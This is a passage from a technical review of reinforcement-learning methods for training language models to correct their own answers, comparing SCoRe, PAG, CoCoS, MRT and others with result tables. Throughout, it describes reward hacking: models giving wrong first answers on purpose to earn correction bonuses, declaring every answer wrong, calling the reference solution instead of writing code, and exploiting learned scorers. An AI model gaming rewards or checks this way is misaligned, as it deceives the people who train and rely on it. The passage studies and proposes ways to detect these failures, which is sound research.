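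The second stage also trains the first attempt, but only on responses where both attempts are right or both are wrong. The reward of 1 for a correction therefore never makes a wrong first answer more likely. A version that skipped the first stage averaged 69.8 on the seven benchmarks, below the full method's 71.7 but far above the untrained model's 62.2. This restriction may therefore be enough to keep training from breaking down, although first-attempt accuracy during that run would be better evidence.

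*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) separates credit in a different procedure. The model answers a problem, checks its answer and gives a verdict of "right" or "wrong". It writes a second answer only if the verdict is "wrong". Each correct answer or verdict earns a reward of 1, and the second answer also receives an improvement bonus with a multiplier of 1. The turn discount is 0, as in SCoRe.

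They tested this choice by changing how credit moved between turns, and each change produced a different failure:

- When later rewards also counted towards the verdict, the model called every answer wrong. This triggered a second attempt, whose reward the verdict then shared.
- When only the last output earned a reward, the model called every answer correct and never revised. Its first answers kept improving on the training problems.
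- When the first answer earned nothing of its own but shared the verdict's reward, the model produced arbitrary first answers. According to Jiang and colleagues, these gave it easy wrong answers to identify.

In the last case, final accuracy rose normally because the model corrected itself afterwards. The incentive came from the reward for checking, so rewards other than the improvement bonus can also lead a model to fail its first attempt on purpose.

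Separate credit has a drawback. A wrong first attempt sometimes contains a useful idea that leads to a correct second one, but with a turn discount of 0, the first attempt gets no credit for that idea.

### Normalising answers and verdicts separately

Jiang and colleagues trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates each output's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. Standard practice is to normalise advantages over the whole batch, which in PAG contains both answers and verdicts.

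Suppose the verdicts in a batch have an average advantage of +0.2 and the answers −0.2. The overall average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and training still makes verdicts more likely on average and answers less likely, even though solving and checking are different tasks. Normalising the advantages of answers and verdicts separately centres both on zero. It also stops a wide spread among the verdicts' advantages from shrinking the differences between those of the answers.

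They tested the bonus and the separate normalisation on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaging 32 responses to each of 500 MATH problems:

| Separate normalisation | Improvement bonus | First answer (%) | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| No | Yes | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Yes | No | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 62.2 | 65.2 |

The bonus helped only with separate normalisation, where it added half a point. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Multipliers of 5 and 10 did no better than 1. A small effect would be expected mathematically, since with separate credit the bonus mainly gives second attempts more weight.

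Deciding when to revise mattered more. When the model had to revise every answer regardless of its verdict, it soon stopped changing its answers. When revision depended on the verdict, the model kept changing its answers, and final accuracy was higher.

The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 91.2% of its right answers and 65.8% of its wrong ones. With 62.2% of its first answers correct, it would send about 30 of every 100 problems for revision, including 25 with wrong answers. The net gain was 3 problems per 100. The model failed to fix most of the mistakes it found, so finding them was no longer the main obstacle.

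Jiang and colleagues also rebuilt SCoRe, using the smaller multiplier of 1, and compared it with plain two-attempt training on correctness. Each cell shows accuracy on the first and final answers. The 7B column averages results from four mathematics benchmarks, and the other columns show results on the 500 MATH problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
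| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Two attempts, correctness only | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

On the two models tested only on MATH, SCoRe's final answers were no better than those from plain two-attempt training. On the 7B model, they were half a point better. This is some evidence against SCoRe, but the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the researchers say they used no KL regularisation in reinforcement learning, and SCoRe's Stage I depends on a KL penalty to keep the first attempt from changing much.

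### Training the second attempt first

Tang and colleagues got their best results by dropping the improvement bonus and changing the order of training. In the first stage, the model writes one draft of the code and then eight revisions of it, which GRPO compares with each other. Drafting badly brings no advantage, because all eight revisions start from the same draft and GRPO trains only the revisions. The second stage trains both the draft and the revision on the revision's score.

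The table compares this order with some alternatives. The "change" column covers only charts for which both programs ran, so it leaves out gains from repairing code that crashed.

| Training | First score | Second score | Change | Improved (%) | Made worse (%) | Repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt only | 79.8 | 82.6 | +0.72 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Second attempt, then both | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
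| Both, then second attempt | 83.6 | 85.0 | +0.02 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 46.7 |
| Half single attempts, half revisions | 82.7 | 83.4 | +0.05 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 63.0 |
| Second attempt, then both with bonus | 83.7 | 83.5 | −0.03 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 81.1 |

The order of training makes a large difference to how well the model learns to revise. Tang and colleagues suggest that starting by training both attempts makes the model's outputs less varied, so it explores too little to learn to revise later. Copying had the same effect in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

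In the run that Tang and colleagues call "turn-wise" training, the model repeated its code on 63.0% of charts. The run used half the samples for ordinary single-attempt training and half for revisions, with no improvement bonus. The result therefore doesn't show that separate credit fails, and it doesn't test SCoRe's combination of a bonus with a turn discount of 0.

Adding the bonus in the second stage raised repetition to 81.1%. That run also gave the first attempt a weight of 0.5, which could have encouraged copying by itself. The better order improves the final chart only modestly. Its second attempt scores 86.0, compared with 85.5 when both attempts are trained at once with a bonus of 0.1 and a first-attempt weight of 0.5.

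### Making corrections more common

Reinforcement learning has few corrections to reward when a model almost never fixes a mistake. Ding and colleagues added "Wait" to the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of their model already trained to reason. The model changed 0.3% of the answers from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. Fixes stayed below 1% when they trained with a prompt that encouraged self-correction.

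One solution is to recombine responses. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, each with a first and a second attempt. Pairing every first attempt with every second attempt gives 64 combinations. If one response has a wrong first attempt and another has a right second attempt, joining them creates a correction that the model never wrote. The training program keeps the eight original responses and adds eight combinations. It chooses the added ones to balance successes and failures, and among the successes it prefers corrections.

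This works only because the second attempt is a complete new solution. A sentence such as "the error is in step three" would make no sense after somebody else's draft. So the method seems to teach the model to solve the problem again after a wrong answer, more than to find and fix a particular mistake.

The average scores on the seven benchmarks show how much recombination contributed:

| Training | Average score |
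|---|---|
| Correctness reward, 8 responses | 66.6 |
| Correctness reward, 16 responses | 70.7 |
| Ding's method without recombination | 67.4 |
| Ding's method with random recombination | 68.6 |
| Full method | 71.7 |

Separating the two attempts without recombination gave a result close to ordinary training on eight responses. Recombination added 4.3 points, of which 3.1 came from choosing the combinations carefully instead of at random. The full method beat ordinary training on 16 responses by 1.0 point and took 28% less time per step, because it generated only eight new responses. But training collapsed when the researchers let first attempts serve as second attempts and vice versa. They attribute the collapse to differences between the two kinds of text.

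### Which reward is more stable?

A correctness reward usually does less harm than an improvement bonus when it fails. A model that copies its first answer wastes the second attempt, but its first answer may still be better than before training. In Tang's run without a bonus, the first score rose from 75.2 to 81.8 even though the model repeated nearly half its code. When the model exploited the bonus, its first score fell to 66.7, which would be a serious problem for a user who asked for only one answer.

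The division isn't strict. A bonus can end in copying, as it did when Tang and colleagues gave the first attempt a weight of 0.5. A reward without a bonus can also be exploited if the checker has a loophole. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often wrote code that called the reference solution it was supposed to replace.

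According to *Kevin*, a weak model rarely solves the task without cheating, so the programs that cheat may be the only ones in a group to receive any reward. Normalisation then gives them a large weight. The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but it also left the harder parts of some programs untouched, so they tightened the checks.

The improvement bonus creates an additional loophole even when the checker is perfect. In Ding's example, the checker correctly marked D as wrong and B as right, but the reward for that sequence caused the problem.

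### Signs in the training curves

Four measurements, taken together, usually distinguish copying from exploitation and from useful revision:

| Measurement | Behaviour collapse | Deliberate first failure | Useful revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | Often rises | Falls, or drops below a run without the bonus | Holds steady or rises |
| Unchanged answers | Become much more common | Become rare | Remain common when the first answer is right |
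| Wrong → right | Stays rare or becomes rare | Rises sharply | Clearly exceeds right → wrong |
| Right → wrong | Becomes rare | Can stay low | Stays low |

The correction gain alone can't distinguish the last two columns. Tang's exploited run improved 87.5% of charts and made only 2.3% worse, which would look like excellent self-correction to anyone who didn't check the first drafts. It is best to compare first attempts with those from a run without the bonus after the same number of steps, because they can improve for a while and still fall behind.

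The share of unchanged answers can also be misleading. With a first-attempt weight of 1, Tang's model repeated its code on just 5.1% of charts, yet it improved only 1.4% of them and made another 1.4% worse. It was evidently changing the code for most charts without changing the score. Jiang's plain two-attempt model, by contrast, changed its answers less and less often during training, but revision still raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 1.9 points. Counting unchanged answers separately for right and wrong first attempts would be more informative, since a model should keep the right ones.

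Total reward can rise while accuracy falls, so it is a poor guide to progress. Under Ding's reward, a model that is right on both attempts 80% of the time and wrong on both otherwise earns an average of 0.6, while a model that always fails first and gets 70% right on the second attempt earns 0.7. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) likewise reports that in longer tasks with rewards for intermediate steps, the accumulated reward kept rising while the reward for the final outcome fell. Plotting the two rewards separately would reveal the problem.

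Reading a sample of responses can reveal problems that don't show up in the averages. In Ding's example, the first answer contradicted the working above it. A program could look for such contradictions by comparing the answer reached in the working with the one submitted. An occasional mismatch may be a slip, but if mismatches became more common and each was followed by an easy correction, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to give a wrong answer first.

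## Can progress be measured more finely than right or wrong?

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, an improvement bonus rewards only revisions that turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a program passes 2 of 10 tests and its revision passes 9. Both versions fail, so both get a reward of 0, and SCoRe's bonus is 10 × (0 − 0) = 0. The bonus would also be 0 if the revision went from 9 tests to 2. Even after training, the SCoRe model got about a third of the MATH test problems wrong on both attempts. On such problems, neither the outcome reward nor the bonus distinguishes a nearly correct answer from a nonsensical one.

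Some researchers give partial credit for wrong answers, for instance by counting the tests a program passes. Others estimate how likely the work so far is to lead to a right answer. In the experiments that compare these measures most directly with ordinary training, partial credit added about three points of accuracy, and estimating the chance of success added about one. The estimates also take a lot of extra computation.

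### Counting the tests a program passes

CoCoS, a method for training small models to revise their own code, comes from *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, whose researchers saw SCoRe's training collapse on such models. It scores attempt $t$ by the share of tests it passes, $r_t$, so the program above would go from 0.2 to 0.9. For two attempts, the number used in training, the total reward is

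$$R = \gamma r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1 ,$$

and training credits both attempts with this total. With more attempts, the total still consists of the first score and the improvement at each later attempt, with each term multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every attempt that follows it. The paper calls $\gamma$ a discount factor, but it is not the turn discount used so far. It sets how much the scores of earlier attempts count. CoCoS sets $\gamma$ to 0.5. Going from 0.2 to 0.9 then earns 0.8, while going from 0.9 to 0.2 earns −0.25.

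The researchers considered rewarding only the difference, $r_2 - r_1$, but expected the model to make its first attempts worse on purpose. Their training curves confirmed this:

| $\gamma$ | Reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $r_2 - r_1$ | First attempts often got worse |
| 0.5 | $r_2 - 0.5\,r_1$ | Both attempts improved; CoCoS uses this setting |
| 1 | $r_2$ | The two attempts stayed closely tied, and the model did not learn to correct itself |
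| 2 | $r_2 + r_1$ | Training became unstable |

The researchers could not use SCoRe's KL penalty on the model's first attempt, because it had caused the collapse. Of the small Qwen model's wrong second attempts, 93% differed from the first by 5% or less, compared with 32% for Gemini. If the two attempts are nearly identical, a penalty on changing the first also limits changes to the second. A version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned to write two different attempts did not collapse under the same kind of penalty.

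CoCoS uses $\gamma$ to restore part of the first-attempt reward that SCoRe leaves out. Only $\gamma = 1$ restores all of it, and the total reward is then just the final score. At $\gamma = 0.5$, even with the finer measure, a model can still raise its total by writing a worse first attempt, as long as its second score falls by less than half as much as its first.

The trained Qwen model apparently didn't learn to give wrong first answers on purpose, perhaps because it was not good enough at fixing mistakes. Its second attempt passed every test in 96% of cases where the first had done so, but in only 20% of cases where the first had failed. A wrong first answer earns more reward on average only when the gap between these rates is below 50 percentage points, and here it was 76. A stronger model might fix deliberate mistakes much more easily.

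Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on other programming problems so that it would write code in a format the test program could read. They then trained it on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and compared several methods:

| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Gain (points) | Fixed (%) | Spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.0 | 10.2 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
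| Fine-tuning on examples of one and two turns | 44.2 | 44.4 | +0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the second attempt only | 46.4 | 48.6 | +2.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| CoCoS | 45.0 | 54.2 | +9.2 | 11.0 | 1.8 |

The starting score of 9.0% makes the improvement look larger than it was. With three worked examples in the prompt, the original Qwen model scored 43.8% on its first attempt and 44.6% on its second. Compared with those scores, CoCoS barely improved the first-attempt score but raised the second-attempt score by almost ten points.

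With CoCoS, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's accuracy rose from 48.2% on the first attempt to 60.4% on the second, a gain of 12.2 points. Training only the second attempt produced a larger gain of 19.0 points but a lower final accuracy, because only 36.4% of first attempts were right.

To isolate the effect of partial credit, the researchers kept the formula but went back to scoring each attempt as pass or fail. On MBPP, Qwen then improved from 45.0% to 51.2%, compared with 54.2% under partial credit. So partial credit accounts for about 3 points of the 9.2-point gain, and the model learned most of its self-correction without it. The share of individual tests that went from passing to failing also fell, from 3.4% to 1.9%. On HumanEval, partial credit raised the scores of both attempts by 4.9 points, so the gain from correction stayed at 3.0 points.

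The share of tests a program passes can be a poor measure of how close it is to being correct. One of the paper's examples asks for a function that detects duplicates in a list. The model's first attempt had the right logic but the wrong function name, so it failed every test and scored 0. Two of the three tests expect "true", so a correctly named function that always returns "true" would score 0.67. Fixing the name takes one edit, whereas the higher-scoring function would need its logic written from scratch.

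Many tasks have no tests to count. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit on mathematics problems that a model solves by writing and running code. It compares the code in a wrong attempt with the code in right attempts at the same problem, and gives the wrong attempt a reward of up to 0.5 for similarity. The full method, which also changes how training credits each turn, averaged 51.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. If every attempt in the group is wrong, there is no right attempt to compare with, so the model gets no partial credit on the hardest problems.

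### Estimating the chance of success

A half-finished solution to a mathematics problem has no answer to grade, so process reward models score each step instead. Some were trained on human judgments of whether each step was correct, which are expensive to collect. Others were trained on automatic estimates, made by having a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

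*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a step should be scored by how much it changes the chance of success, not by the chance of success after it. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 60% to 55%, and a step in another solution raises it from 30% to 50%. Scoring by the chance after each step ranks the first step higher, although it made success less likely. Scoring by the change gives the first step −5 points and the second +20.

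The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the model being trained finishes it, the bonus adds no new information, because the policy gradient already credits each step, on average, with its effect on that model's chance of success. Like SCoRe's bonus, this one would only make the average update larger. Setlur and colleagues therefore use another policy, which they call the prover, to finish the solutions.

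The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. It can be the original model, allowed several tries with only the best result kept. Suppose a step raises the model's chance of success on a single try from 10% to 20%. With four tries and a perfect way of choosing among them, the chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step earns more credit. With 32 tries, it rises from 97% to almost 100%, so the step earns very little. A prover can even be weaker than the model in training, as long as its results distinguish that model's good steps from its bad ones.

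Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict these changes and added its predictions to the outcome reward for Gemma 2 models. This raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier step scorers trained on automatic estimates had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

### Paying for progress within a long response

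Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT) measures progress over longer stretches than a single step. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a response into episodes. In the paper's analysis of a reasoning model, a new episode starts where the model interrupts its reasoning with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". An episode can also be a complete attempt at the problem.

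To estimate the chance of success after an episode, a program stops the reasoning there and tells the model that time is up and it must give its best answer so far. The program does this several times from the same point, and the share of right answers is the estimate.

Write $J_j$ for this share after $j$ episodes, and $J_0$ for the share before any reasoning. Episode $j$ then earns

$$\text{progress}_j = J_j - J_{j-1}.$$

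If the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first episode and then falls to 0.4 in the second, the episodes get rewards of +0.3 and −0.1. MRT multiplies these rewards by a constant $\alpha$ and adds them to the usual reward for a right final answer.

SCoRe gives its bonus only when the second attempt itself is better than the first. MRT can reward an episode that doesn't contain a better answer. For example, it rewards ruling out a bad approach if doing so makes the model's best guess more accurate.

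MRT also applies its reward to the first episode, which removes the main reason to fail on purpose. A bad start that lowers the chance of success from 0.2 to 0 gets a reward of -0.2, and returning to 0.2 only cancels that penalty. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one.

The goal behind the bonus is to reduce cumulative regret, which measures how far a model falls short of the best possible performance over a whole response:

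$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(J_j^{*} - J_j\big)\Big].$$

Here $J_j^{*}$ is the chance that the best policy the original model could learn, given the same number of episodes, succeeds. Nobody knows this policy, so for their measurements Qu and colleagues compare the model with a perfect one that is right from the first episode. In the example, the regret is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

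A slower response might still have a 0.2 chance of success after one episode and reach 0.4 after two. Its regret is higher, at 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. But both responses end with the same chance of success, so they earn the same outcome reward on average, and their progress bonuses add up to the same +0.2. The bonus can favour the faster response only if training takes into account what happens before the end.

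In its reinforcement learning version, MRT does this by cutting a response after a random number of episodes and sampling several continuations. In half of them the model answers immediately, and in the other half it reasons further first. Suppose 2 of the 4 immediate answers are right, and 3 of the 4 later ones. The group's average is 0.625, so before any rescaling, the responses that kept reasoning get an average weight of +0.125 and those that stopped get −0.125. Training then makes the model more likely to keep reasoning from that point, or to stop there if stopping had given better results.

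### Do long responses make steady progress?

Qu and colleagues first used forced answers to study DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B without training it further. This model is smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and had learned to imitate its reasoning. They grouped the model's responses to competition problems by length, from 6–10 episodes up to 41–45, and measured accuracy at different points.

Accuracy rose with each additional episode in the short responses, but in the long ones it often did not rise and sometimes fell. Long responses tend to come from hard problems, where slow progress is expected. But when the researchers stopped these responses early, sampled several answers and took the most common one, the results were better than those from further reasoning with similar compute, so the model could have got more out of the reasoning it had already done.

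This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection leaves the answer unchanged. It also indicates that the extra reasoning may be wasteful even on hard problems.

### How much did MRT improve results?

Qu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the second of which had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 responses per problem. The last column is the average of five benchmarks, two of which are not shown separately.

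| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, no further training | 42.8 | 36.7 | 83.0 | 54.5 |
| DeepScaleR, GRPO | 44.5 | 39.3 | 81.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepScaleR, penalty for length | 40.3 | 30.3 | 77.3 | 50.8 |
| DeepScaleR, MRT | 47.2 | 39.7 | 83.1 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill, no further training | 28.7 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 44.9 |
| R1-Distill, GRPO | 29.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
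| R1-Distill, MRT | 30.3 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 47.1 |

The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold gain over outcome-reward training, based on the ratio of the improvements. DeepScaleR improved by 1.4 points with MRT and 0.5 with GRPO, while R1-Distill improved by 2.2 points with MRT and 1.1 with GRPO. The final averages differ by only about one point.

Ratios of such small numbers are also sensitive to small changes. If GRPO had improved DeepScaleR by 1.0 point instead of 0.5, MRT's advantage would have been 1.4-fold. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 2.7-point difference on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem.

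Qu and colleagues call the gain statistically significant and point out that both models had already learned from reinforcement learning or from a model trained with it, which left less room for improvement. MRT matched or beat GRPO on nearly every benchmark. There is reasonable evidence that MRT helps, but the effect is small.

The paper also claims that MRT uses tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as GRPO, meaning it needs about two thirds as many to reach the same accuracy. To measure this, the researchers plotted the accuracy of majority votes against the total number of tokens used. On the AIME training problems, MRT's individual responses were only slightly shorter than GRPO's, and both stayed around 5,000 tokens. Directly penalizing length shortened responses more, but it lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy by 3.7 points.

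In another experiment, closer to ordinary self-correction, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote a solution, identified the step where it had gone wrong, and continued from there. GRPO used 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT in this setting.

### Finding the part of a response that mattered

Two methods from 2026 try to credit the right part of a response without training a process reward model. Both deal mainly with agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions.

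In *R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews a failed attempt and identifies the turn where it went wrong. It then tries again from that turn, using its own advice. Training removes the advice from the corrected attempt so that the model learns to act correctly without it. Because the two attempts are identical up to the restart, the training update leaves that part out and compares only what followed.

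With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.928 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 0.720 for GRPO. Little of this gain came from the more precise credit, since the model still scored 0.914 when Shi and colleagues applied the update to the whole attempt instead. Removing the extra weight on successful attempts lowered the score more, to 0.881. As with Ding, Qiu and colleagues' recombined answers, producing more successful examples may help more than measuring progress precisely.

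*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADRS, a method in which the model first acts without help. A frozen copy of the model then reads the response along with written advice for the task, and a program records the probability the copy assigns to each token. A token's reward is positive if it is more probable than the average for its step and negative if it is less probable. These rewards sum to zero within each step, so they shift credit between tokens without changing the response's total.

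A token can also be probable because it is a common word. To limit this problem, ADRS can give the token rewards more weight when responses with higher scores also tend to succeed. After 150 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B completed 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks with ADRS and 75.0% with GRPO. By 300 steps, it had reached 96.1% with a version of ADRS and 86.7% with GRPO, so some of the early advantage came from faster learning. ADRS needs useful advice for each type of task, while ordinary GRPO does not.

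### What a finer measure costs

Estimates of the chance of success are noisy unless the model gives many answers at each point. In one version of MRT, the model gives 20. In the example that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.4, the standard error of each measured change would be about 0.15, so the rise of 0.3 would probably stand out from the noise but the fall of 0.1 would not. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Training can still work because the errors tend to average out over many responses, but the model learns less from each one.

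A response with ten episodes would need 200 forced answers. These are short compared with the reasoning, but the model must read everything up to that point for each one. MRT's reinforcement learning version saves computation by using one random cut instead of measuring every episode.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that MRT needs more computation in training than outcome rewards do. They expect MRT to perform better even when both methods use the same total computation for training and use combined, but they have not tested this. Such a test matters because more sampling can help by itself, as it did for ordinary training in Ding, Qiu and colleagues' experiments with images.

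A method that needs less compute is to track the probability the model assigns to the known right answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) rewards the change in this probability after each turn. This requires one extra pass of the model over the text per turn, but no extra answers. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that rewards of this type need a reliable estimate of success at every turn, which some tasks don't provide. The probability could also rise for a bad reason, such as the correct number appearing by chance in an unrelated calculation.

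Developers may also be able to encourage progress without measuring it during training. DeepScaleR's developers first limited responses to about 8,000 tokens and later allowed 16,000. Qu and colleagues compared saved versions of the model from the two stages and found that the one from the 8,000-token stage had lower regret at nearly all response lengths. The shorter limit may have discouraged unproductive episodes without any bonus.

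A model can also find responses that a learned scorer overrates. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this happening with a scorer trained to judge helpfulness, whose ratings could rise while performance on complex reasoning fell. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, and using a model to score steps leads to reward hacking and extra work retraining the scorer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules instead.

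The objection about learned scorers applies to some measures of progress more than others. CoCoS runs tests, and MRT compares forced answers with known solutions, so neither needs a model to judge the quality of a step. Setlur and colleagues use a learned verifier, which carries more risk. Their good results are consistent with DeepSeek's experience, since a scorer can be useful for a while before the model learns to exploit its errors. Retraining the scorer on the model's latest responses could correct some of those errors, but DeepSeek wanted to avoid that extra work.

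## Which reward carries over better to unfamiliar problems?

In the comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of the reward, models trained with a progress reward and models trained only on correctness reach similar final accuracy on unfamiliar problems, though how much of that accuracy comes from revision can differ. On recent AIME problems, one SCoRe model gave worse first answers than a model trained on correctness alone, but gained about twice as much accuracy by revising them.

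Problems can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a reward that helps with one may not help with another:

- The problems may be new but of the same kind, such as the 2025 AIME after training on earlier years.
- They may come from another benchmark or domain, such as HumanEval after training on MBPP.
- The model may get more attempts or tokens than it had in training.
- The mistakes it has to correct may be unlike its own, such as those in a program another model wrote.

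Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini on 500 new MATH problems of the same kind as those it was trained on, so this was a fairly mild test of how well the training carries over.

### Why revising might help with something new

Kumar and colleagues suggest that self-correction should carry over to unfamiliar problems because a model that revises has an adaptive policy, meaning its next action depends on both the problem and its earlier attempts. They cite *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), which studies the benefits of such policies, and compare self-correction to that paper's task of classifying something over several guesses.

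Suppose a program labels photographs and may guess again after a wrong label. It can memorize the training photographs, so it never needs a plan for the second guess during training. For a new photograph, it might estimate a 60% chance of a cat and a 40% chance of a fox. An adaptive program would switch to "fox" after "cat" fails, but one that ignores its earlier guesses would keep answering "cat" and never get the foxes right.

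This example differs from intrinsic self-correction because being allowed a second guess reveals that the first was wrong, whereas a model asked to revise gets the same instruction whether or not its first answer was right. Without new information, the model should still rate a cat as more likely and keep its answer. The first attempt helps only if it yields new information, for instance when the model substitutes its solution back into an equation. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differ.

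Improvements in first answers can also carry over to unfamiliar problems. Training on single attempts improved Gemini's first answers to unseen MATH problems about twice as much as revising improved the SCoRe model's answers. The argument about adaptive policies does not imply that this advantage would disappear on another benchmark.

The argument also supports revising in general, not the improvement bonus in particular, because a model trained only on correctness can also have an adaptive policy. The bonus helps only if it keeps the model revising when a correctness reward would let it stop.

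Hard problems make revision look better under either reward, because there are more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to spoil. Revision gained the SCoRe model 4.4 points on MATH. If the model fixed the same share of wrong answers and spoiled the same share of right ones on a benchmark where only 20% of first answers were right, it would gain 11.1 points. Even if it fixed mistakes half as often, it would gain 5.3 points. A large correction gain on a new benchmark therefore doesn't show that the skill carried over fully, and final accuracy is a better basis for comparing rewards.

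### SCoRe on other benchmarks

SCoRe's largest reported gain is on a benchmark the model did not train on. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, which has 164 problems and, unlike MBPP, does not show the model any test cases. The last two columns convert the published percentages to numbers of problems.

| Method | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Gain (points) | Fixed, of 164 | Spoiled, of 164 |
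|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.7 | 56.7 | +3.0 | 13 | 8 |
| Untrained, Self-Refine prompts | 53.7 | 52.5 | −1.2 | 16 | 18 |
| Pair-SFT | 56.1 | 54.3 | −1.8 | 7 | 10 |
| SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | +12.2 | 25 | 5 |

A split as uneven as SCoRe's 25 to 5 would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, which is strong evidence that its ability to revise carried over to HumanEval.

On first attempts, the trained model got two fewer answers right than the untrained model. The whole improvement came from revision, as we would expect from the argument about adaptive policies. But there may be a simpler reason that first attempts did not improve. Their prompt included three worked examples in training and none on HumanEval.

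Kumar and colleagues did not test a model trained on MBPP with a correctness reward alone, so these results don't show whether the bonus was necessary. Their experiments with the small Gemma 2 model also lack this comparison, although those results are available for each stage of training.

For Gemma, the researchers extended SCoRe to three attempts by splitting Stage I into two parts. The first part is the same as the original Stage I, and the second rewards the third attempt while holding the first two in place. Stage II then trains all three attempts and adds a bonus for each improvement over the previous attempt.

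They tested the model on MATH and on two other benchmarks. Functional MATH changes the numbers in MATH problems, and MathOdyssey is a much harder collection. Each cell gives accuracy over three attempts, in percent.

| Training so far | MATH | Functional MATH | MathOdyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 → 16.8 → 17.0 | 21.4 → 20.7 → 20.9 | 4.1 → 3.9 → 3.6 |
| Both parts of Stage I | 16.6 → 18.4 → 23.2 | 17.7 → 20.4 → 24.8 | 2.3 → 2.8 → 4.1 |
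| Full SCoRe | 23.0 → 24.0 → 24.0 | 23.4 → 25.7 → 25.6 | 3.9 → 5.2 → 5.7 |

On Functional MATH, accuracy at the third attempt rose by 4.7 points in total, and 3.9 of those points came in Stage I, which rewards correctness and gives no bonus. An outcome reward can evidently teach revision that carries over to unfamiliar problems, provided the training prevents the model from just improving its first answer and copying it.

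On MathOdyssey, most of the improvement came in Stage II, but it was small. The benchmark has 387 problems, so the rise from 3.9% to 5.7% over the three attempts is seven problems. Stage II also starts training the first attempt, so the improvement in that stage may not come from the bonus.

Stage I left first-attempt accuracy almost unchanged on MATH but lowered it by 3.7 points on Functional MATH and 1.8 on MathOdyssey. The KL penalty applies to answers to the training problems and seems to have preserved first-attempt accuracy less well on other problems. Part of Stage I's large correction gain on the new benchmarks therefore comes from worse first answers. Stage II mostly reversed the drop in first-attempt accuracy.

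### What a correctness reward can carry over

The best-known evidence for outcome rewards on unfamiliar tasks is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to revise their answers in sequence, using an outcome reward, then tested them on tasks with changed rules. They concluded that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised fine-tuning memorizes.

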